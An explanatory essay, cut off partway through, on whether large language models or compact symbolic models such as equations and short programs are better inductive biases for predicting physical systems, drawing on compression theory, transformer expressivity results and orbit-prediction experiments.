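# Large language models and compact symbolic models as inductive biases for modelling the physical world

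## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of them use a network design called the transformer, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions and to reason. People now also ask them physical questions, such as where a thrown object will land, which law fits a set of measurements, or what a robot's next movement will do. Physics has long answered such questions with compact models, which have short descriptions, such as an equation with a few constants or a short program. The question is which of the two is the better starting point for learning how the physical world behaves. The two can also be combined, since an LLM can write a compact model.

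Large language models and compact symbolic models can both serve as world models, which represent the state of an environment and predict how it changes, including after an action. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. A planner is an algorithm that likewise chooses actions by trying them out in a world model.

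The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine what it does next. If we ignore air resistance, the state of a ball in the air is its height and velocity. A ball dropped from a roof and a ball thrown up from the street will move identically after they fall past the same window at the same speed, even though they started differently. A single photograph of a ball does not give its state, because it leaves out the velocity. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the change of state as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A predictive world model approximates that distribution, often from observations that show only part of the state.

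Researchers disagree about how much more the term should require. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found AMI Labs, uses it for something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, requires a persistent, stable and updatable representation of a set of entities. A video game's physics engine, which tracks objects and their positions and motions, meets his definition. It is disputed whether anything inside an LLM does.

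### Four ways to predict a falling ball

A camera records a ball dropped from a balcony. The ball has fallen 4.9 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, 19.6 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and 44.1 centimetres after 0.3 seconds. How far will it have fallen after 0.5 seconds?

The equation for a falling body is d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, which is the only unknown constant. Any of the three later measurements fixes g at 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives an answer of 122.5 centimetres.

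A physics program stores the ball's height and velocity and moves time forward in small steps. Every thousandth of a second, it adds 0.0098 metres per second to the velocity and moves the ball accordingly. After 500 steps the ball has fallen 122.7 centimetres, with a small error because time moves in steps. But the programmer can add a floor, a bounce or a gust of wind in a few lines. A world model written in this form, whether by a person or an LLM, is called a program world model.

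A structured model has known features of physics built in, such as objects, symmetries or conservation laws, and can still be a neural network. Here its designer could fix the rule that force changes velocity and velocity changes position, and have the network learn the force from recorded drops. Four positions would hardly be enough for that, but with more recordings the network could learn the air drag on an oddly shaped object without being given a formula.

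An LLM receives the four measurements as text and produces an answer token by token. It can reach 122.5 in several ways. It could use the equation, which appears in textbooks in its training data. It could also extend a pattern in the numbers without using any physics: the ball covers 4.9, then 14.7, then 24.5 centimetres in successive tenths of a second, each figure 9.8 more than the last, so the next two are 34.3 and 44.1. If it has access to a computer, it could write the program just described and run it. The correct answer alone does not show which method the LLM used, and the method matters once the ball hits the ground.

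### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch result

The four measurements alone are not enough to settle the answer. Suppose we add the term 100·t(t − 0.1)(t − 0.2)(t − 0.3), in metres, to the equation. The term is zero at all four recorded times, so the new curve fits the data exactly as well as the old one, but it puts the ball at 242.5 centimetres after half a second. If we replace 100 with −100, the curve puts the ball within three centimetres of the hand at that time. Nobody would believe either curve, but the reason for rejecting them has to come from something other than the data.

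Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning method to prefer some explanations over others when the data allow several. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner's inductive bias as the functions it tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. The falling-body equation has an extreme bias because it allows only one family of curves. The structured network allows many more, all of which obey its built-in rule. An LLM's bias comes from the design of the network, the training procedure and the training text, and was never written down explicitly.

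No bias is best everywhere. The computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s with the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learner beats another on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible worlds. Suppose a learner has seen the first three tenths of a second of the ball's motion and must say whether the ball will be below a chalk mark at some later moment. For every conceivable world in which the answer is yes, there is another with the same observations so far in which the answer is no. If all worlds count equally, any answer is right in half of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact statement that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples over all two-class problems. It also cites a variant that does not use averages, in which every learner has some task on which it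 does badly and another learner is perfect.

How good a bias is depends on the world in which it is used. The falling-body equation is an excellent bias for a steel ball dropped from a balcony but a poor one for a sheet of paper, for which the structured network would do better because it learns the drag.

The theorem covers "all possible worlds", and if each counts equally, nearly all of them are patternless. How much it restricts a learner in practice therefore depends on how closely our world resembles them. Goldblum and colleagues make the lack of pattern precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Of all strings of a given length, at most a share of 2^(1−k) have a program shorter than the string by k bits or more. For a saving of 21 bits, that is about one string in a million. Real data do have patterns, and Goldblum and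 colleagues conclude that one general learner with a bias towards simplicity can serve many fields. This is consistent with the theorem, which leaves open which biases suit our world.

Description length, a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the data given that model. A plain list of a thousand positions of falling balls, each recorded to the nearest millimetre over a range of about a metre, takes about 10 bits per position, or 10,000 in all. If the equation predicts each position up to an error with four possible values, the errors take 2 bits each, so the total is 2,000 bits plus perhaps a hundred for the equation. A learner that minimises description length will therefore choose the equation over the list, and over the curves with the extra term. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, relies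 on the same preference.

### Three uses of an LLM

Whether an LLM is a good inductive bias for physics depends on how people use it. They use LLMs in three ways, and what counts as a good bias is different in each.

In direct prediction, the LLM predicts what a physical system will do next. Its weights stay fixed, and the measurements appear only in the prompt. A good bias makes the LLM more likely to produce the continuation that actually happens. Most of that bias comes from text, which is full of Zhu's "events, interactions, actions, and their consequences", and it can help or hurt the predictions. Suppose the ball falls on an invented planet where g is 14, so that the recorded distances are 7, 28 and 63 centimetres. The right answer for half a second is then 175 centimetres. An LLM that relies on the textbook value of g will answer 122.5, which contradicts the measurements in its prompt.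 Zhu warns that standard training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

An LLM can also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on a new task, here with physical data, and so changing its weights. It may predict badly at first. In this case, a good bias is a starting point from which the LLM can learn the right law from a modest number of recorded drops, rather than merely fitting the drops in the training set. The fair comparison is with a network of the same design that starts from random weights, because only the difference between the two can be attributed to the text.

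A transformer trained on data other than text is not an LLM, so studies of such models are easy to misread as studies of LLMs. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits and then fine-tuned it to predict forces. Their experiment is evidence about the network design and about learning by sequence prediction, but only indirect evidence about models trained on physics textbooks.

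The remaining use is to have the LLM write a compact model, which then makes the predictions. For this, the LLM doesn't need to be good at arithmetic or at predicting where the ball will be. Its bias is good if it proposes the right formula or program early. Wrong proposals do little harm, because a computer can test each one against the measurements and discard those that fail. This also works for the invented planet, since the LLM can write ½gt² from memory and a fitting routine can then find that g is 14.

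Some current systems fall between pure direct prediction and a program that runs on its own. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and its organiser, ARC Prize, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved them using a compact symbolic model. The LLM both wrote the symbolic description and worked with it. In one puzzle it noted the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, and matched each operation to a control. The announcement, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), gives a score of 63%, or 99% with a different connection between the LLM and the test. The puzzles are tidier than physical systems, with exact rules and no measurement error.

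### Standards of comparison

Four standards recur in the evidence, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Sample efficiency is how little data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. The falling-body equation needs one timed position, whereas a network without built-in physics may need thousands of drops. But the equation draws on centuries of physics, and the LLM was trained on text that includes the equation. A comparison is therefore informative only if it reports both how much data about the system each method used and what each was given beforehand.

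An out-of-distribution test checks a model's accuracy on conditions outside the range of its training data, such as an object falling on the Moon when the model was fitted to data from Earth. High accuracy inside that range doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it. Quanta Magazine describes a model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random and its performance collapsed. The model was designed like a language model but trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares Kepler and Newton, who could both predict the orbits of planets, though only Newton's laws also covered cannonballs and tides. The test is hard to set up for an LLM because its training text covers so much that few real conditions are certain to be new to it. One way around this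 is to test it on invented planets.

The methods differ most in how much computation each prediction takes. The equation takes a few multiplications and the program a few thousand simple operations, while an LLM runs its input through billions of parameters or more for every token. This difference matters for a planner that tries out thousands of actions before each movement. If an LLM writes a program, it does the heavy work only once, and each prediction after that takes little computation.

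The last standard is whether a person can inspect the model. Anyone who has studied physics at school can check ½gt² and see where it will fail. With a neural network, researchers often rely on a probe, a small model trained to estimate a quantity, such as force, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Vafa and colleagues point out, not that the network uses it.

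AlexNot, a program-finder without any neural network, shows how far the standards can diverge. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of abstract puzzles, at $0.000035 per task, and that a person can read all of its reasoning. The leading LLMs of late 2026 solve far more of that test but cost far more.

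### Who takes which side

LeCun thinks the next advance will come from systems that learn to predict the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most of the real world is not predictable, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He would still use a neural network, but one that predicts in a compressed, abstract representation. Marcus instead objects that LLMs lack explicit symbols. He called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic world models, and said the key open question is how robust that ability is.

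The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* for combining language with probabilistic programs (programs that include chance) and Bayesian models of thought. He also doubts that larger world models alone will reproduce the richness of human cognition, as he says in an article that 蒋 (2026) translated into Chinese, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*.

The opposing view is that general learners with more data will do better. Goldblum and colleagues provide a theoretical argument for it. In the same Chinese article, Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind argues as an engineer that the core framework exists and that what remains is data, computing power and scale. Hafner's system, Dreamer 4, learned from video recordings of a computer game rather than from text, so one can share his confidence in general learners and still doubt that an LLM is the right one.

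## Theoretical arguments: simplicity, data and built-in structure

Description length gives both camps an argument, because it measures the size of a model and the errors of its predictions in the same unit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the cost of data x under a model H as

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

The first term is the length of the model, and P(x | H) is the probability the model assigns to the data. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and an outcome with a predicted probability of 1 in 8 takes three. A complicated model therefore has to predict well enough to save more bits than its extra length adds.

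### A law and a network in bits

A law of motion with three 32-bit constants and a 250-character program to apply it, stored at 8 bits per character, would take 2,096 bits. A network of 109 million 16-bit weights, the size of the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues trained, takes about 1.74 billion bits, more than 800,000 times as many.

The number of items the network needs to match a shorter model's total description length is the difference in model length divided by the bits the network saves per item. In the orbit data, each coordinate of a planet falls into one of about 7,000 bins, so a plain list takes log₂ 7,000, or 12.8 bits, per coordinate. Even a network that predicted every coordinate with certainty would need 137 million coordinates to match the list. A network that leaves 2 bits of error per coordinate would need 1.74 billion to match a law that leaves 3.

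Vafa and colleagues had 20 billion tokens, nearly all of them coordinates. With that much data, a network needs to save only 0.09 bits per coordinate to make up for its size, so its size hardly matters. But they simulated their planets with Newton's laws, and on average no network can predict data better than the law that generated them. A network could achieve the saving on a falling sheet of paper, which simple laws describe badly. Size therefore counts heavily against a network when data are scarce or the law is nearly exact, and much less otherwise.

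*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into a theory of what networks learn. The description of a model has a fixed length, while the description of its errors grows with every new item. A learner that minimises the total length will start with a crude, short model and switch to a longer one once there are enough data for the reduction in errors to outweigh the model's extra length.

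### Paying for errors instead of weights

Defenders of neural networks reply, with good reason, that nobody needs to transmit the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains this with an example in which Alice and Bob have the same 50,000 pictures, but only Alice knows which of ten categories each belongs to. Listing the labels for Bob takes 166,000 bits. Sending him a trained network at full precision takes more than 428 million bits, so the network looks like a very inefficient way to describe the labels.

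In prequential coding, Alice and Bob instead start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends the first few labels as a plain list, and both train their networks on them. The still-identical networks then predict the next batch, and Alice sends only the bits needed to correct the predictions. Both retrain on all the labels so far and repeat the process. Bob ends up with the same weights as Alice, although she never sent them. Sending all the labels takes 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the plain list, and the final network is 93% accurate.

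The network is now penalized for the errors it makes while learning. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes this penalty as the area under the learning curve, which makes it a measure of sample efficiency. A large network can still score badly on this measure. Blier and Ollivier's best network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 pictures, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Someone with forty measurements of a new material never reaches that point, whereas a handful of measurements may be enough to fit a law with three unknown constants.

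Prequential coding also assumes that Bob already has the learning program. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* points out that the full description length must include this program. For a network that starts from random weights, the program is a short training script. For a fine-tuned LLM, it is either the pretrained weights or the whole text corpus and the script that trained on it. Whether an LLM gives a short description of new measurements therefore depends on whether its pretraining is counted. The length of an equation does not include the centuries of physics that led to it, so it seems fair to leave out the LLM's pretraining too and count only the errors each model makes on the new measurements.

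### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured both kinds of code length for actual LLMs. Any model that gives probabilities for the next symbol can compress files by giving likely symbols short codes. The team used DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, an LLM with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. The weights stayed fixed, so this was a form of direct prediction.

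Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image and speech files larger. Something in large-scale training on text had produced a predictor that could pick up unfamiliar patterns from the 2,048 bytes it was given.

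If the weights are counted as part of the compressed output, Chinchilla makes the data larger. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which brings the images to 14,048% of their original size and the speech to 14,021%. Chinchilla saves about a tenth of the file size compared with PNG, so it would have to compress more than a terabyte of images before the savings exceeded the size of its weights.

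The experiment is good evidence that an LLM's bias extends beyond language, but weaker evidence about physics. A model can predict a pixel well because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, without representing any object in the picture.

### Solomonoff induction and the preference for short programs

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of a preference for simplicity in the 1960s. His method gives every program that could predict the data a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then takes the weighted average of their predictions. A program 40 bits longer than another starts with about a trillionth of the shorter one's weight. If the extra term in the contrived curve for the falling ball adds 40 bits to the formula, the curve starts with the same disadvantage against ½gt².

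Delétang and colleagues state that, over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most as many extra bits as the best program is long. If the best program is the 2,096-bit law above, the predictor needs at most 2,096 extra bits in total. This guarantee makes the scheme an ideal, but no computer can carry it out, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for given data.

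Real networks resemble the ideal to some extent. Goldblum and colleagues built integer sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and larger versions assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than smaller ones did. In a second test, untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive strings of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones. GPT-2 networks trained on text showed the same tendency more strongly.

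Part of an LLM's preference for simplicity comes from the network design and part from the training text. But the tests used very simple material, and the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. For example, a program describing collisions can be short in a language that has a single symbol for "conserve momentum". A transformer in effect has its own language, and a program that is short in that language may not be short in the language of physics.

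### Short to write, long to run

Solomonoff's weights don't depend on how long a program takes to run, whereas a transformer can take only a fixed number of consecutive steps to produce each output token, however long the problem is. This is because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole input in parallel. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of constant depth can solve without becoming impractically wide.

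*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates the role of depth with the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A short program reads the string and flips a switch at each 1. A transformer can instead compare pairs of digits in its first layer, combine the pairs into fours in the second, and so on. This method takes ten layers for a string of 1,024 digits and twenty for a string of a million.

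Some tasks have no such shortcut. In the shell game, someone hides a pea under a cup and repeatedly swaps the cups. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) classes tracking the pea among the hardest state-tracking problems, which no transformer of fixed depth can solve for arbitrarily many swaps. The result assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

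*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to mechanics. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation. Predicting where the balls end up is therefore, in general, as hard as running an arbitrary program. If some programs cannot be sped up by working in parallel, which is again a standard but unproved assumption, then the same is true of some billiard predictions, and a network of fixed depth cannot make every such prediction in one pass.

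Liu and colleagues add two practical caveats. The result concerns the worst case, so most actual systems may have shortcuts, such as ½gt² for the falling ball. An approximate answer may also be good enough even where the exact one requires every step. They prove a similar limit for diffusion models, the technique behind many video generators. A structured network avoids this limit if it advances the state one step at a time, as a physics program does.

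Still, the two kinds of simplicity differ. A law of physics is simple if it takes few symbols to write, whereas a prediction is easy for a transformer if it takes few consecutive steps to compute. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries fully describes the automaton's law.

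They trained transformers on such data, not on text, to predict the row many steps later. Those that had to predict it directly learned growing collections of special patterns, such as shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Other transformers worked through the intermediate rows. These did worse than the first group with little computing power, but above a certain amount they suddenly did better and their estimated description length dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule. The data followed the same rule throughout, so the first group failed to find it because too few steps were available to them.

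### What written reasoning adds

An LLM can take more steps by writing them down. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought. In the shell game, the LLM can write the position of the pea after each swap, so no single pass has to follow more than one swap.

How much chain of thought helps a transformer depends on the length of the chain. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain proportional to the logarithm of the input length, about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little. A chain proportional to the input length is enough for the shell game and similar tasks. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that transformers can simulate any computer program if the chain has no length limit. *A Tight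 Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even slightly more steps make new problems solvable.

Experiments on LLMs are broadly consistent with this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning improved results only on benchmarks made of inherently sequential problems. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which the accuracy of a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without intermediate steps.

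These theorems show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* acknowledges. Written reasoning also takes far more computation than running a program. If an LLM of Chinchilla's size wrote out the 500 steps of the falling-ball program at ten tokens a step, it would perform roughly 700 trillion operations, while the program needs fewer than two thousand. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* likewise warns that tracking every small change of state in text wastes computation and fills the model's limited input space. Written reasoning therefore removes the theoretical barrier to direct prediction, but it is a poor way to run a simulation and a much better way to write one.

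### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs, which he has made in talks since 2023, concerns this dependence on long sequences. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)ⁿ of staying correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for one of 5,000.

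The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. It treats errors as independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. An LLM can reread its work and correct a wrong sign, and many wordings lead to the same right answer. If the formula described current models, longer reasoning would make their results worse, but *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that longer chains of reasoning often accompany better results on hard problems. It also proves that a chain can raise accuracy above what a shallow circuit can reach only if it contains a series of steps that each depend on earlier ones, and that longer inputs require a longer series. Some problems therefore require long dependent sequences, even though these are a source of error.

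The argument is stronger in one respect for physical prediction, because errors can grow even when every step is plausible, at a rate set by the system. If a system enlarges existing errors by 10% per step, the total error after 100 steps is about 138,000 times the error made in each step. A program that rounds at the sixteenth digit still has about ten correct digits, while an LLM that writes four digits per number has none. In a system that shrinks errors by 10% per step, such as a swing slowing down, the total never exceeds ten times the error of a single step, and four digits may be enough.

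Delétang and colleagues saw something similar when they had Chinchilla continue half-finished rows of pixels. The continuations were plausible at first but got worse as they grew longer. LeCun's argument is therefore a serious objection to long direct predictions of unstable systems. It does not apply in the same way to an LLM that writes a simulator, because a mistake in the code is there from the start and comparing the simulator's output with measurements can reveal it.

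### Whether text is too thin

LeCun's other argument, from 2024, compares the amount of data in an LLM's training text with the amount a four-year-old child has seen. The training text is about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at LeCun's estimate of 20 million bytes per second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 1,000 trillion bytes, roughly fifty times as much. He concludes that most knowledge of the physical world does not come through language.

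But a model may not learn as much from a byte of video as from a byte of text. Finzi and colleagues tried to measure the difference using "epiplexity", the length of the model that best compresses the data within a given computing budget. It counts learnable structure and leaves out noise. They trained networks of up to 160 million weights on web text, chess games and small pictures. The pictures contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail. The text contained the most structure. Estimates for a trillion tokens of each kind of data also gave language more structure than images or video.

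This undermines the comparison of bytes, but it does not show that models can learn physics from text. Epiplexity also covers structure such as grammar and the habits of web forums, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee usefulness for a particular task. Zhu's observation that text is full of actions and their consequences is partial evidence that models can learn physics from it. Yet people rarely write down how far a nudged cup slides, because everyone knows roughly what happens. LeCun is therefore probably right that text contains little information for predicting the slide directly. Fine-tuning on recordings can supply the missing detail. A model that writes programs needs that detail least, because textbooks explain the laws of friction and an experiment can supply the coefficient.

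### Missing models, and knowing a law without applying it

Marcus objects to how LLMs store what they know. A programmer can find a person's entry in a database and change it, but nobody can find such an entry in an LLM or say which procedure updates it. He contrasts LLMs with ants, which keep a running record of their position as they wander and so can walk straight home.

His main example is chess. LLMs play the opening well, because thousands of games begin the same way, but later they lose track of the board and make illegal moves. When asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, ChatGPT correctly answered no and explained why, but it made that same illegal move in a game.

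The theory in the previous sections explains only part of this. With certain ways of recording moves, chess is among the hard cases of state tracking in *Olmo Hybrid*, so a transformer that doesn't write down the board must fail in long enough games. But Marcus also reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, a reasoning model from 2025, to make illegal moves after as few as four and six moves. A deep network can easily track a game that short, and a reasoning model can also write out the board, so o3 evidently didn't keep track of the position even though it was able to. These examples are from 2025 and were chosen because they show failures, so they don't give error rates for the models of late 2026.

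Marcus's broader claim that everything LLMs do is mimicry is harder to defend, because predicting a text can require reasoning that its author didn't do. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective story: to predict the culprit's name, a model has to work out the solution, although the author may have chosen it at the start. They tested the idea on transformers trained on chess records. Some read the moves and then the final position, while others read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it, which is harder. The second group learned more structure and was later better at judging which side was ahead.

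The queen and the knight also illustrate the difference between stating a law and applying it, which are easy to confuse. Training on textbooks rewards a model for stating the law. To apply it to numbers, the model must also extract the state from the problem, keep it up to date and carry out the calculation in the right order. The words "force equals mass times acceleration" are a common string that a network can store using little capacity, but applying them to five colliding balls takes a computation whose length depends on the balls.

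To predict a physical system directly, an LLM must know the relevant law, keep track of the system's state and do the arithmetic. An LLM that writes a program must know the law and be able to turn it into code, but an ordinary computer then handles the other two tasks. This answers much of Marcus's objection, because the program contains the explicit, updatable model that he says the network lacks.

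### Objects and causes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that learning should start from some built-in knowledge. Infants expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through one another, apparently before they have had much chance to learn this. People also build causal models, which represent what causes things to happen as well as what tends to occur together. Lake and colleagues contrasted people with a DeepMind network that learned Atari games from about 924 hours of play each. In the game Frostbite, the network scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours.

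Such knowledge reduces the data needed because it shortens the model's description. Ten particles that attract each other form 45 pairs. A network with no built-in representation of objects may have to learn each pair's interaction separately, whereas a structured network applies one shared function to every pair and so learns the interaction once, from 45 times as many examples. If the particles all obey the same law, the shorter model is also more accurate.

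Goldblum and colleagues accept that structure helps but prefer to encourage it rather than impose it. They combined a small image network with a large, flexible one and penalised use of the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets, while each network alone did well on only one of the two. They also cite work in which transformers without built-in symmetries learned to respect symmetries better than networks designed around them. A built-in assumption therefore helps most when data are scarce, and it does harm when it is false.

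The argument about causes holds up better as data increase. A barometer falls before a storm, but turning its needle by hand does not bring rain. A learner that only predicts has no reason to treat the needle differently from the air pressure as long as the two always move together. Marty and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which the task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and a set of watermarks provided another clue that was hard to memorise.

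Their theory predicts that a learner will rely on colour when it has few examples, on shape when it has more, and on the watermarks as well when it has a great many. The networks they trained did the same. Too little data favours a crude shortcut based on colour, while too much can favour an elaborate one that includes the watermarks and fails as soon as they change. More data of the same kind will therefore not always lead a network to the cause, but data from more varied conditions can, as can experiments in which someone turns the needle.

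For an LLM, this problem is partly remedied by training text, which includes statements that barometers do not cause storms. Lake and colleagues wrote before LLMs existed in their present form and did not consider a learner that could read about causes. Here too, though, an LLM may know a fact without applying it.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The most influential case against built-in knowledge is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

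The record since then mostly supports Sutton. Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers have taken over tasks for which engineers once designed separate systems. The cellular automaton experiment is a small supporting example from physics, because a general network with enough computing power apparently found the compact rule by itself. Weather forecasting, which has decades of measurements and well-developed simulators, provides a larger test.

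Liu and colleagues qualify the lesson. More computing power usually means more processors working in parallel, which does not help with a problem whose steps must be done in order. They argue that progress on physical simulation requires more consecutive steps. The lesson also depends on having enough data to learn from, and a laboratory with forty measurements cannot get more data by adding processors.

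Some general methods still use built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned its strategy without human games, but its programmers gave it the exact rules, which served as a compact, perfect world model for its search. DeepMind's later MuZero matched it without being given the rules, though only after a great many games. Symbolic regression and program search are also general methods that improve with computing power. Sutton's argument counts against hand-written answers, but it doesn't settle whether the result of a general method should be a large network or a short equation.

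Sutton does not consider LLMs a clear example of his "bitter lesson". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use enormous computing power but said they also rely on a vast amount of human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. He argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they get no feedback from the world when they are wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

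That criticism applies to a model trained only to continue text. Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose outcomes a computer can check, and Zhu expects such interaction to strengthen whatever implicit picture of the world the models have. In physics, a separate program can also supply the correction that Sutton finds missing, by testing the laws an LLM proposes against measurements.

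## Training experiments: do sequence models learn the laws behind motion?

In theory, a network that predicts motion accurately may have learned the law behind it, or only patterns that happen to fit its training data. To find out which happens in practice, researchers train networks on motion simulated from a known law and then test what the networks have learned.

Most of these networks are transformers trained from scratch only on coordinates, game moves or video frames, so they are not LLMs. They share an LLM's design and, in most cases, its training objective of predicting the next item in a sequence. The experiments test the effects of these shared features, but not the effects of what an LLM learns from text.

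### Ten million solar systems

For their orbit model, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the mass of the Sun, and the orbits had shapes like those of known planets around other stars. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, which is tiny compared with the star's. The team recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of all its bodies, taken a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest.

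The team then converted the coordinates into tokens. Each axis ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and they divided it into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide and with its own token. The transformer trained on 20 billion of these tokens, learning to predict each one from those before it.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Going by the team's error figures, repeating each planet's last position would account for more than 99.8% of the variation around the orbit's average position. The transformer still predicted orbits very well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this simple guess for the next step,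 and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it had only fitted curves, as Kepler did with ellipses, or had learned something like Newton's mechanics.

### How the inductive bias probe works

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's history affects its future motion only through its present state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A network that has learned this should treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same state, even in a new task. The inductive bias probe tests for this by retraining the whole network and measuring how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the network unchanged.

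The simplest system in the study is a counter on a line of five squares. The counter starts on square 1, and at each move it steps left, steps right or pauses. The state is the square the counter is on. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state.

The team first trained a network to predict the next move in random sequences. They then gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 sequences, each marked with the label of its final square. Then they recorded which labels the network predicted for other sequences. They did this for 100 random labellings, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

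Two measures summarise the predictions. Write φ(x) for the state after sequence x, and m(x) for the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. Averaged over labellings and pairs of sequences, the measures are

respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state: the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

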